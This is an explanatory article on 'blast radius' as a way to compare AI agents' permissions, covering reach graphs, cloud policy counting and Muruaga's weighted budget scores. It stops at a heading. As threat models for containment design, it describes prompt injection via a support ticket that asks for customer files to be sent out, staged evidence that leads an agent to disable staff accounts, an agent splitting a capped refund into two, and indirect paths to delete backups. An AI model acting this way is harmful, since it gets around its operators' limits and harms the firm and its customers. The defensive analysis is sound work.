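# Blast radius as a measure for comparing the permissions of AI agents

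## What blast radius means for an AI agent

The blast radius of an AI agent is the worst harm it could do through one mistaken or manipulated action, given the tools and credentials it holds. The phrase comes from explosives, where it means the distance within which a bomb does damage. Engineers who run large internet services borrowed it to mean the share of customers that a single fault can hurt, and security teams use it for the systems an intruder can reach with one stolen password. Now that companies give language models access to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, people who design and secure those models use it too.

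Blast radius is used mainly to compare the permissions an agent could be given. For example, a firm that wants an assistant to handle support tickets has to decide whether one that can read every customer's file but can't make payments is safer than one that can read a few files and issue refunds. There is no settled way to make this comparison. Some authors count what the agent can reach, some compute a weighted score, some estimate the loss in money, and some keep a separate measure for each kind of harm.

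### Agents, tools and permission sets

An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop, whereas a chatbot only writes text. A tool is a function outside the model, such as searching the ticket system, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model writes a request that names the tool and gives the details (refund order 1182, $40). Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before it picks its next step. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, includes a checkpoint in that loop. In its version, the agent takes in inputs and tool results, forms an intention, and issues an action that the host system permits or denies.

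*Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper on the damage agents do to the people who deploy them, defines an agent more formally as four parts, ⟨M, T, E, π⟩: the language model M, the tools T, the possible states E of the agent's environment, and the policy π that governs what the agent does. Running the agent produces a sequence of actions that takes the environment from a starting state to another. Estimating the agent's blast radius means holding the tools and the environment fixed and assuming that the policy is as bad as it could be.

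A permission set consists of the tools and credentials an agent has for a job and the limits on both, such as a maximum refund. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to other systems. A limit belongs in the set only if software outside the model enforces it. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observing that a warning in the agent's instructions removes none of its capabilities. If the refund tool can pay out $10,000, a line in the prompt asking the agent to stay under $500 leaves the worst case at $10,000.

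### Mistakes and manipulation

An agent can do damage by mistake, such as when it misreads a ticket and refunds the wrong order, or clears a live database it took for a test copy. Someone can also steer it into doing damage. *Owner-Harm* distinguishes these cases, defining harm as direct when the agent itself is the proximate cause and indirect when an adversary manipulates the agent's policy into producing the harmful actions.

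The best-known way to steer an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts for someone else. The material can be a web page, an email, a log entry, a database record or a support ticket. For example, a customer might write a ticket that complains about a late parcel and, three lines further down, tells the assistant to send a hundred customer files to an outside address. The model receives its operator's instructions and the ticket as one stretch of text. Jarmak explains that nobody can catch the hostile part by checking whether it changed the agent's behaviour, because tickets are supposed to do that. Filters catch familiar wordings, but an attacker can reword the instruction or split it across several documents.

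In a staged scenario, someone arranges false evidence so that the agent believes drastic action is justified. For example, a forged security alert and a couple of fake messages from worried employees might all suggest that an intruder has taken over the staff accounts. The agent concludes on its own that it should disable the accounts. Because the messages contain no instruction to do so, a filter that looks for smuggled commands has nothing to detect.

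An agent's blast radius is the same whether the agent made a mistake or someone deceived it, though the difference matters a great deal to an investigator. Once a request reaches the refund tool, its cause doesn't affect how much money the tool can pay out. Shi and colleagues note that an agent keeps its high-privilege access whether an attacker has compromised it or it is merely hallucinating, that is, treating something false as fact. Jarmak similarly separates what can reach the agent from what the agent can reach afterwards, and calls the authority that remains after someone has redirected the model the decisive backstop.

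Another reason to leave the trigger out is that nobody has dependable figures for how often agents go wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies banks' credit risk formulas to agents, points out that harmful actions are rare, that their frequency drifts, and that adversaries actively work to invalidate any estimate based on the past. A worst case can be described without such an estimate, but it doesn't show how likely it is. The usual alternative is expected harm, the harm of an event multiplied by its probability, which can't be calculated dependably without those missing figures.

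Still, a mistake can lead to more or less any action available to the agent, most of which are harmless, while an attacker looks for the most harmful one. The same data leak can also do more damage in an attack. If a file of customer records goes by accident to a supplier, who deletes it, the damage is far less than if a thief gets the file. Because blast radius is a worst case, whoever estimates it should assume an attack rather than a mistake.

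In symbols, for a permission set P,

B(P) = max H(a), over every action a that P allows,

where H(a) is the harm that action a would do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, have nearly the same thing in mind. Their "Blast Radius Control" pattern wraps an agent in nested layers (a sandbox around the process, then limits on files, on network access, on the rate of requests and on spending) so as to cap the maximum damage from any single action. Others mean something narrower by the term. The financial-stability paper counts the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope, and treats severity as a separate factor. In *Bounded Agents* (2026) the blast radius is a set of resources, each with a score between 0 and 1, that still fit within a budget. Most of the disagreement comes down to H, and to what counts as one action.

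### What reliability engineers contributed

Reliability engineers assume that parts will break, and plan for how much else will break with them. They work in terms of failure domains, groups of things that fail together when one fault occurs. *Describing fault domains* defines such a group as a set of components that share a single point of failure. People sometimes misjudge the boundaries. Jarmak discusses an incident in which a production database and its backups looked separate on the architecture diagram but were in one failure domain, because a single path led to both. If an agent can delete both a database and its backup, the two belong to the same failure domain.

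The standard remedy is to divide a service into cells. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, compares them to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, shares no state with the others and handles its own subset of requests. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell using a key, such as the customer's number. With N equal cells, a fault in one cell reaches 1/N of the customers. If a firm had 50,000 customers and ten cells, a bad software update in one cell would affect 5,000 of them.

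That arithmetic holds only while the fault stays in its cell. AWS's *Should a Single-AZ cell fail over if an AZ becomes unavailable?* says that the company designed cells mainly for overload and faulty deployments, not for failures of a shared dependency. (An AZ, or availability zone, is a separate group of data centres.) If all ten cells check passwords with the same login service, an outage of that service affects all 50,000 customers.

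Shuffle sharding isolates workloads better with the same machines, as Amazon engineer Colm MacCárthaigh explains in AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. His colleagues devised it for Route 53, Amazon's service for translating domain names into network addresses, because attackers kept flooding individual customers with fake traffic and enough extra capacity for everyone would have cost too much. MacCárthaigh's example has eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases.

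If all eight workers serve every customer, a request that crashes whichever worker handles it will take down the whole service, because each time a worker crashes, its work moves to another. If the workers are instead split into four fixed pairs and each customer is assigned to one pair, the same request crashes only one pair, and a quarter of the customers lose service.

Shuffle sharding also gives each customer two workers, but lets the pairs overlap. For example, one customer has workers 1 and 4, and another has 1 and 8. Eight workers make (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the customer on workers 1 and 4 sends the bad request, only customers with exactly that pair lose both their workers. With customers spread evenly across the pairs, that is 1/28 of them, compared with 1/4 under fixed pairs.

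Of the other 27 pairs, twelve contain either worker 1 or worker 4 (two choices for the broken worker, six for the healthy one), and fifteen contain neither. For the firm with 50,000 customers, about 1,800 lose service, 21,400 lose one of their two workers, and 26,800 are unaffected. Fixed pairs would have cut off 12,500. The 21,400 keep their service only if their software retries on the healthy worker. AWS states this condition, but it is easy to forget when the figure of 1/28 is quoted alone. The advantage grows quickly with scale. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and gives four to each domain, which makes some 730 billion combinations, enough for every domain to have its own.

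These fractions depend on where the engineers drew the boundaries, so calculating them doesn't require predicting which part will break or why. That makes blast radius attractive as a measure for agents, whose errors are hard to predict. An agent's credential sets its boundary, as a cell wall does in a service divided into cells. A login that opens every customer record is like a service without cells. If the login opens only the records of customers with open tickets, most of the customer base stays out of reach whatever error the agent makes.

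Boundaries can also be set in time. In the conference talk *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Tang (2024) pairs containment in space, such as cells, with containment in time, meaning quick recovery and self-repair. A daily cap on an agent's refunds also contains damage in time, but differently, by restricting how much can go wrong before someone next checks the accounts.

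Chaos engineers deliberately break parts of a live system, by shutting down servers or cutting network connections, to see whether the rest keeps working. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the field's short manifesto, lists "Minimize Blast Radius" among its rules and makes the engineer responsible for containing the fallout of an experiment. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in O'Reilly's book on the subject, opens with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which grew out of a test of the backup power supply for the coolant pumps. According to the chapter, a well-designed experiment causes "only a few customers a small amount of pain". Under this rule, people choose the blast radius before the experiment starts. A firm that is unsure of a new agent can do the same by first using it with only fifty customers.

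### What security contributed

Computer security has an older version of this idea in the principle of least privilege, which says that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Although they were writing about unauthorised use of computers, their main reason for the principle was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They also noted that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

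The other security question is how much an attacker can reach with one stolen credential. A Google book chapter on designing resilient systems explains that programs in a large data centre run under roles, and each role has credentials that other services accept. An attacker who takes over one program can pose as its role anywhere on the network and read whatever any other program under that role can read, which in effect compromises all of them. The chapter therefore recommends giving different programs different roles. For example, a service that handles photos should not share a role with one that handles text chats, even if one team runs both. The chapter also recommends replacing credentials regularly, so that an attacker has to keep stealing new ones and risks detection each time.

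The same reasoning applies to an agent that borrows an employee's login, so its worst case includes everything that employee could do. It may also include more than the employee's current permissions allow, because the agent may be able to change those permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user called O'Hara can access file X. Looking for O'Hara in the list of people with access to X isn't enough. One also has to check whether O'Hara can edit that list, then whether O'Hara can change who may edit it, and so on up.

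Least privilege and a small blast radius often go together, but least privilege concerns whether an agent needs its permissions, while blast radius concerns how much harm the agent could do with them. An agent whose job is to purge old databases needs permission to delete databases, so it can satisfy least privilege and still have an enormous blast radius. An agent that can read a dozen public price lists it never uses violates least privilege but endangers nobody. Least privilege also doesn't help much in choosing between two designs that both do the job without unneeded permissions, which is where a measure of harm would be most useful.

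Huang and Zhou point out that shrinking an agent's blast radius also takes away capability, and they regard finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its work as the designer's central challenge. But people will leave an agent alone for longer if they know the worst it can do. Huang and Zhou mention Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line, whose sandbox makes a fully automatic mode possible because it limits the damage.

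### Where the analogy strains

When a server crashes, it stops working. The fault can spread to other servers, as in the eight-worker example, but it stays the same fault. A misdirected agent keeps acting and adapts. Shi and colleagues describe how the result of each action updates the agent's picture of the world, which the agent then uses to plan its next action. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that the firm owes a customer $900 and request a refund, which the refund tool rejects because of its $500 ceiling. The agent may well issue two refunds of $450 instead. The persistence its developers wanted is enough to cause this, without any malice.

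The number of steps between reviews therefore matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives a formula for it. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h at one in a thousand, 100 steps without review give a 9.5% chance of harm and 200 steps give 18.1%. The paper describes the effect of doubling T as more than proportional, but by its own formula the chance of harm slightly less than doubles. The more serious weakness is that the formula gives every step the same chance of harm, regardless of what came before. An injected instruction stays in the text the agent reads and can affect every later step. Harmful actions would then come in runs, and the chance of a first one would be a poor predictor of how many follow.

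A single action is an unreliable unit for measuring blast radius because an agent can repeat it many times. If each refund can cost a firm at most $500, an agent that issues a thousand overnight can cost it up to $500,000, even though no individual refund looks alarming. Jarmak suggests an audit that lists every destructive action an agent can take without a new human decision. People are arguably more worried about what an agent can do between two human decisions than about what it can do in a single tool call.

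In their examples, the reliability engineers also measured only one kind of harm, customers losing service, so 1/10 and 1/28 are directly comparable. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three categories: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use to people entitled to it. An outage belongs only to the last category, while an agent with broad permissions can do all three and also spend money. Outages end, but some of an agent's actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects. The usual example is a sent email. Quick recovery, which is half of Tang's programme, can't retrieve customer records that have already leaked.

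Cells protect customers only if the copies fail separately, but the same trick may work on every agent built on the same model.

### Three permission sets for one firm

The following example shows where the measures give different results. A hypothetical firm with 50,000 customers and 400 staff is considering three permission sets for an assistant. The model is the same in each case, so any difference in possible harm comes from the permissions.

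| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | All 50,000 | Only customers with open tickets, at most 200 a day | All 50,000 |
| Issue refunds | Up to $500 a time, no daily cap | Up to $500 a time, at most $5,000 a day | No |
| Send email | To anyone | To any customer with an open ticket | To staff only |
| Change staff accounts | Can disable any of the 400 | No | No |
| Change infrastructure | Can delete the production database with its backups | No | No |

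A firm might end up with set A if it gave a support assistant an administrator's login and planned to restrict it later. Set A includes every action that B or C allows, so its worst action is at least as harmful as theirs, and its blast radius is at least as large, however one defines harm. The worst action in A is probably deleting the database. This would also delete the backups, so a single action could leave the firm with no copy of its own data.

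A single refund, though, is capped at $500 under both Set A and Set B, so the two differ on refunds only over time. Under B, the agent reaches its daily limit after ten full refunds and has to wait until the next day, while under A it can continue until somebody notices. B also limits the agent to the records of 200 customers a day, or 0.4% of the total. At that rate, it would need at least 250 days to read every file, even if every customer opened a ticket.

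B and C are harder to rank, since neither contains the other. With C, the agent can read all 50,000 files on the first morning, but it can't pay out money or write to anyone outside the firm. With B, it can read only a small fraction of the records, but it can pay out $5,000 a day and send messages to people the firm does not control, any of whom could have opened a ticket to get a payment or a message.

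## The view that blast radius is what the agent can reach

The simplest way to measure blast radius is to list everything the agent can reach, without judging how bad it would be to lose each item. Jarmak defines blast radius this way, as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorization decision. That includes whatever the agent can reach through its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and through any service that will act on its behalf.

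Under this definition, a thousand overnight refunds with set A all fall within the radius, because nobody has to approve them. If a manager had to approve each refund, the agent could reach only the queue of requests. Most services check permissions automatically on every call, so Jarmak seems to use "authorization decision" to mean a fresh grant of authority. In one example, a person or a separate policy check approves the rollback of one service to one earlier version, and the token that permits it expires after the call.

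### The case for measuring reach alone

What an agent can reach depends on how a firm has configured its systems, so measuring it does not require predicting what the model will do. Shi and colleagues argue that such prediction is impossible in general. They imagine a checker that can always tell whether a given agent will ever break its permission rules. They then describe an agent instructed to simulate a program and to delete the root directory only if the program finishes. Checking this agent would therefore show whether the program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can determine.

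The proof covers arbitrary agents, so it doesn't rule out useful predictions about a particular one. Shi and colleagues draw a different lesson from it, that systems should adjust an agent's permissions while it runs. But their example of an agent with permission to read email suits the case for reach quite well. The agent might summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links, depending on what it has just read. Someone measuring reach doesn't need to predict which, because the mailbox and every account that sends its reset links there are within reach either way.

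A firm can also test claims about reach. Jarmak recommends trying the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity and checking that the system refuses it. The tester then switches to the identity with extra rights and checks that the intended action works but that closely related destructive actions still fail. One refusal shows that the action is blocked in that configuration, whereas a model that behaves well today may not do so tomorrow. The firm has to run the test again after somebody changes a role, a tool or a path by which one service acts for another, but it knows when it has made such a change.

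### Computing reach step by step

The method starts with a list of every identity, credential, tool and resource in the firm. Each becomes a node in a graph. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the first gives access to the second. The agent's reach is every node one can get to from the agent by following edges.

For example, suppose a support assistant has one login, which gives it access to the ticket system, the customer records and a shared folder. The folder contains an old script with a key to the backup store. The payroll system needs a separate login, which the assistant has no way to get.

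| Round | Newly reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support login | The agent holds it |
| 2 | Ticket system, customer records, shared folder | The login opens them |
| 3 | Backup key | The script in the folder contains it |
| 4 | Backup store | The key opens it |
| 5 | Nothing | The search stops |

The login's own permissions cover three resources, but the agent can reach a fourth, which the firm would need if it lost the others. If the firm revokes the key, the number drops back to three. Payroll is out of reach either way. Each edge should also record the kind of access it gives, because an agent that could add files to the shared folder but not open any couldn't read the key.

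The search is easy for a computer even with millions of nodes, but finding all the edges is much harder. An edge that doesn't exist makes the reach look too large, which may create unnecessary work for the firm. A missing edge is worse, because the firm then relies on a boundary that isn't there. Jarmak warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt will miss indirect paths. An agent that can't delete a snapshot directly might still do so by taking on a backup administrator's role, editing an access policy, fetching a stored administrative token, or using an unrestricted helper service.

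Ordinary security tools miss some of these edges too. According to *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on permissions in Amazon's cloud, common tools usually assess one identity at a time and don't fully follow chains in which an identity takes on one role and uses it to take on another. They also don't reliably combine the permissions attached to an identity with those attached to a resource. A login that looks tightly restricted may still be able to open a storage folder in another account because the folder's own policy allows it.

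Tools can also overlap. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examines the tool list of a real agent and treats its reach as everything the tools can bring about, alone or through one another. Blocking the tools for writing files and using the network did not reduce this reach, because the agent could do both from its command shell. Blocking a tool that starts another agent with the same tools did not reduce it either. The agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions, so the exercise is an illustration rather than an audit. But a firm that removes an agent's email tool and leaves it a shell with network access may well have left it able to send email.

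An agent's effective reach is everything it can affect, whether or not anyone intended it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's direct radius and its effective radius, which also includes the agent's influence through others.

### Reach between agents

Agents can also do damage through other agents that rely on their work. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, apply the same kind of search to a financial institution's inventory of agents. In their graph, an edge runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls the first as a tool. They prove that when an agent fails its behavioural test, the system blocks all of that agent's descendants in the graph and no other agents. They call this set of descendants the agent's blast radius.

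Their simulation has 17 agents and 15 edges. They force AG-01, which manages trade execution, to fail. AG-05 and AG-07 use its output directly. AG-10 and AG-11 depend on AG-05, AG-13 depends on AG-07, and AG-15 depends on AG-10. The system blocks those six and leaves the other ten running. It blocks AG-10 even though AG-10 also takes input from AG-04, which passed its test, because one tainted source is enough.

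The exact match between blocked agents and descendants holds by construction, as Narayanan and Nagaraj say, because their rule blocks any agent with a failed or blocked agent upstream. The simulation shows that the program applies the rule correctly, but not how failures would spread in practice, such as how often a bad output from AG-01 would mislead AG-15, three steps away.

This measure also counts only reach between agents. AG-01 executes trades, but its blast radius of six counts other agents, not trades, accounts or money. AG-17, an indexer with 60 read-only tools, has a blast radius of zero because it has no agents downstream, however many confidential documents its tools can open. Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with tools in a separate risk score. To measure reach to both agents and resources, a firm would need to put them in one graph.

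Their inventory does show how a firm could keep its record of agents' reach up to date. A scanner reads the agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever somebody commits a change to them, then redraws the graph. But it finds only the dependencies that the files declare. If one agent writes to a spreadsheet and another reads it, but no file declares the connection, the graph has no edge between them.

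### One registration, many identities

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how a single credential can give access to many agent identities in Microsoft Entra, the service many companies use to manage logins. An ordinary application has one registration and acts through one account in each tenant (a customer organisation's directory). The registration for agents, called a blueprint, also has its own account in each tenant, but it can have up to 250 agent identities there as well. Each of these can have a user account with a mailbox and access to Teams channels.

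None of these identities has its own credential. To act as one of them, a program presents the blueprint's credential and receives a token for that identity. It then exchanges this token for a second one that lets it act as the agent. Anyone who holds the blueprint's credential can do this for every identity. A full tenant has 501 of them (the blueprint's account, 250 agents and 250 users), compared with one for an ordinary application.

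The design stops an attacker from taking over an agent by adding a new credential to it directly. Microsoft also bars agents from some powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, though not from others, such as Exchange Administrator. But an agent can inherit permissions from its blueprint, and these don't appear on the agent's own record. A graph drawn from the agents' records would leave out those edges.

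The reach can extend to other organisations. If a firm uses a vendor's blueprint, an attacker who adds a secret to that blueprint in the vendor's tenant can act as the firm's agents. Datadog Security Labs compare this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers compromised an application registration in one tenant and gained elevated privileges in another.

A thief with the blueprint's credential could reach all of this. A support agent that falls for a malicious ticket could reach as much only if it can read the credential. It can therefore reach much more if the graph has an edge from the agent to that credential, and the firm can check for that edge in advance.

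### Comparing by set inclusion

Once a firm knows what each permission set can reach, the safe way to compare the sets is by inclusion. One set ranks above another only if it allows everything the other allows and something more. This ranking holds under any definition of harm, so set A ranks above both B and C whichever definition the firm uses.

Software can make this comparison for cloud access policies, the written rules on who may do what. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a request as a combination of who is asking, the action, the resource and the circumstances. The paper's program translates two policies into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second refuses, and for one that the second allows and the first refuses. If it finds neither, the policies are equivalent.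 If it finds only one, the policy that allows that request is more permissive. If it finds both, the policies are incomparable.

For the support assistant, inclusion can't rank B against C, because only B allows refunds and only C lets the agent read the files of customers without open tickets. Unfortunately, the choice between B and C is the one a firm would find difficult.

Trivial permissions can also undo a ranking. Suppose the firm lets the agent read the canteen menu under set C but not under set A. A no longer allows everything that C does, so inclusion cannot rank the two, even though the agent can still delete the production database under A and can do nothing similar under C. Real permission sets differ in hundreds of small ways like this, so inclusion probably leaves most pairs unranked unless one set is an edited version of the other.

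When two sets are incomparable, a plain description of their differences may be more useful than a verdict. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that produces such descriptions. The tool computes exactly which requests a policy allows, or which requests one policy allows and another doesn't. A language model then simplifies the result, and the tool discards the simplification if it differs too much from the exact version. In the paper's user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

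The exact step matters because language models are poor at this work on their own. When Vatsa and colleagues gave reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, the models sorted between 59% and 68% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same models wrote fluent and consistent explanations of the policies, so a firm that asked an assistant to explain its own permissions could easily get a convincing wrong answer.

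### Comparing by counting

Any two policies can be compared by counting the requests they allow. Eiers and colleagues call the number of distinct requests a policy allows its permissiveness, and their program computes it from the same formulas. When neither policy allows everything the other does, they suggest using these counts to decide which is "objectively more permissive".

*Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the finished tool, compares two roles in Google's cloud storage, one that can create files and one that can view them. Neither role includes the other. The tool calculates the logarithm of the number of requests each role allows, which is 1201.07 for the creator and 1202.07 for the viewer. The gaps between the paper's figures fit base-2 logarithms, so the viewer role allows about twice as many requests, presumably because it has two actions where the creator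 has one. A firm can learn very little from this difference about whether it would be worse for a stranger to read its files or to add some.

The counts are so large because, by default, they cover every name a file could have rather than the files that exist. Eiers and colleagues point out that users who know their actual resources can restrict the count to those. But that wouldn't fix the problem in another of their examples, a policy for Amazon's own support systems. In December 2021, Amazon extended this policy and accidentally included permission to read the contents of customers' stored files. After people objected, Amazon removed that permission but kept the other additions.

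In a simplified version of the case, the original policy allowed 24 actions and 4.09 × 10^138 requests. The faulty policy allowed 47 actions and 2.22 × 10^205 requests, and the corrected one allowed 46 actions and 1.78 × 10^205 requests. By Eiers and colleagues' own figures, the dangerous permission increased the number of requests by about a quarter, although they describe its effect as almost an order of magnitude. The additions that Amazon was content to keep multiplied the number by about 4 × 10^66.

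Counting works better when the things counted are alike. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes Zelkova, an Amazon service that checks whether a policy gives access to the public. One of its tests is whether the policy admits more than a set number of internet addresses. That number is meaningful because the addresses are much alike for this purpose.

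Counts can also help tighten a single policy. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a program that takes a policy, a maximum count and a list of requests that must still work, then narrows the policy step by step until it meets the limit. A firm could use this to shrink set A while making sure the assistant can still open tickets and issue refunds.

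For sets B and C, the result depends on what counts as a distinct request. Suppose 200 customers have open tickets today. Under B, the agent can read 200 files, refund 200 customers and email 200 customers, for a total of 600 combinations of an action and a person. Under C, it can read 50,000 files and email 400 staff, for a total of 50,400, so C looks 84 times as dangerous. But a refund request also states an amount. If every amount from one cent to $500 is a separate request, there are 50,000 possible refunds for each of the 200 customers, and B's total rises to 10,000,400.

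| Pair | Set inclusion | Count of actions and people | Count with refund amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A larger | A larger | A larger |
| A and C | A larger | A larger | A larger |
| B and C | Not ranked | C larger | B larger |

Both ways of counting are valid, since the agent's powers are the same and only the description of a refund differs. Inclusion gives the same answer under either description, because splitting requests more finely doesn't change whether one set contains the other.

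*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) raises a different objection, that such methods judge policy documents in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which people use them. Anyone measuring the worst case can accept this limitation, since an attacker can still use a permission that nobody has used for a year.

Giving every item the same importance is harder to defend. Under set A, permission to delete the production database adds one to the count, and so would permission to read a single entry in a colleague's calendar. If the firm replaced the permission to delete the database with permission to read the calendars of all 400 staff, with ten entries each, the count would rise by 3,999, although the agent could no longer destroy the firm's data. Counting the database as 50,000 records would make the count fall instead, but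 then deleting every customer's record would count the same as reading every customer's record. To avoid this, someone has to decide how much each resource and action matters, for instance by giving each one a weight.

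## The view that blast radius should be a weighted score

To compute a weighted score, someone rates each resource or action on a few qualities, such as how many people it affects and whether anyone could undo the damage. They then multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. Deleting a database can therefore count for more than reading a calendar entry.

A weighted score gives every permission set a number, so it can rank any pair, including sets B and C, which set inclusion leaves unranked. Software can also use scores to require a person's approval for any action above a threshold, or to stop the agent when its running total reaches a limit. A firm can agree on a threshold beforehand instead of discussing each of the thousand refunds an agent might issue overnight.

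### A score that works as a budget

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, sets out a scheme of this kind in full. Each resource r gets a score between 0 and 1:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope is the number of people and systems affected, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Irreversibility is the degree to which the firm couldn't undo the damage within its target recovery time. Sensitivity comes from the firm's own classification of its data. The weights are defaults, and a firm can choose others as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. Muruaga gives five example resources:

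| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| External email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

External email comes second, despite its middling sensitivity, because it has the highest possible rating for irreversibility.

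When a session starts, software outside the model sets a budget for the agent, and each action uses up some of it. The agent can access a resource only if its permissions include that resource and the resource's score is no higher than the remaining budget. Muruaga calls the set of resources that pass both tests the agent's maximal blast radius.

Agents often delegate work to sub-agents, and each sub-agent's default ceiling is 0.7 times that of the agent above it. Suppose an agent with permission to use all five resources has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used none of it. It delegates to a sub-agent, which delegates to another, and so on.

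| Position in the chain | Ceiling | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1.0 | All five |
| Sub-agent 1 | 0.7 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.49 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Sub-agent 3 | 0.343 | Calendar entry |
| Sub-agent 6 | 0.118 | None |

Sub-agent 1 loses the database, external email and, by a margin of 0.02, customer records. Spoiling a calendar entry is the only action on the list open to an attacker who takes over sub-agent 3.

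Muruaga proves that reach never grows from parent to sub-agent along such a chain. At each step, the software gives the sub-agent only permissions that its parent also has. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and everything its parent has already spent counts against it, so its remaining budget is no larger. The parent therefore has the permission and the budget to reach any resource that the sub-agent can reach.

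The proof depends on sub-agents inheriting their parent's spending. Suppose an agent has spent 0.7 of its ceiling of 1.0. It has 0.3 left, so it can still edit a calendar entry but not the team document. A sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.7 and nothing spent could edit the document, so the parent could get around its own limit by delegating. If the sub-agent inherits the 0.7 already spent, it has nothing left and can't edit the document either.

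The theorem guarantees less than the table might suggest, because it allows the ceiling to stay the same all the way down the chain. The last agent may then reach as much as the first. Only the default factor of 0.7 forces the ceiling to fall. The theorem also applies to one chain at a time, so it doesn't by itself limit what ten sub-agents working in parallel could do in total.

For approvals, Muruaga uses a second score that combines the irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity of each action. If this score exceeds a threshold, the agent needs a single-use token tied to that action and its details. A manager's approval of a $40 refund would not cover a $400 one. The second score is needed because the budget scores are assigned to resources, so reading the production database uses as much of the budget as deleting it.

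### What happens when the weights change

The theorem holds even if the weights are wrong. The proof needs each resource to have the same score throughout the chain, but it would still work if the calendar entry scored 0.88 and the database 0.14. In practice, though, the weights decide what an agent can do. A firm that worries most about privacy might choose 0.2 for scope, 0.2 for irreversibility and 0.6 for sensitivity.

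| Resource | Default weights | Privacy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Production database | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| External email | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Customer record | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Customer records move from third place to first. With a ceiling of 0.7, sub-agent 1 can send external email, which the default weights prevented, and sub-agent 2 loses access to the team document. So a firm that changed the weights to protect its customers' privacy would give a sub-agent a way to send data outside. The blast radius score alone wouldn't stop this, but Muruaga has other safeguards against it, including separate ceilings on irreversible effects and rules against dangerous combinations of actions.

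A much smaller change reorders part of the list. If the sensitivity weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other two fall to 0.35 each, customer records move above external email, with scores of 0.755 and 0.745.

Some rankings hold under any weights. Muruaga requires that a resource with higher ratings on all three factors never score lower overall, which settles the order of six of the ten pairs. The calendar entry always ranks last, and the team document always ranks below customer records and the database. In the other four pairs, each resource rates higher than the other on at least one factor. For instance, an external email is harder to undo than a leaked customer record, but less sensitive. These are the pairs a firm would want a score to rank, but their order depends on the weights.

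The ratings matter as much as the weights. Muruaga describes both the database and the customer record as restricted data, but rates the database's sensitivity at 0.8 and the record's at 1.0. If both were rated 1.0, the database would score the same on sensitivity and higher on the other two factors, so no weights could rank the customer record above it.

A firm can choose weights less arbitrarily. For the approval score, Muruaga suggests asking experts to rank a list of actions and then finding weights that closely reproduce their ranking. He measures closeness with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and asks for at least 0.8. With five items, that allows one pair out of ten to be in the wrong order. The two rankings in the table disagree on two pairs, so τ is 0.6. The privacy weights would fail this test if the experts agreed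 with the default ranking, and the default weights would fail if the experts ranked customer records first. A firm can use this method to check whether its weights match its experts' opinions, but not whether those opinions are right.

A firm can at least try several plausible weightings and see which rankings stay the same. It can't do this if it buys a calculator that returns a single blast radius score and the vendor keeps the weights secret.

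### Scoring sets B and C

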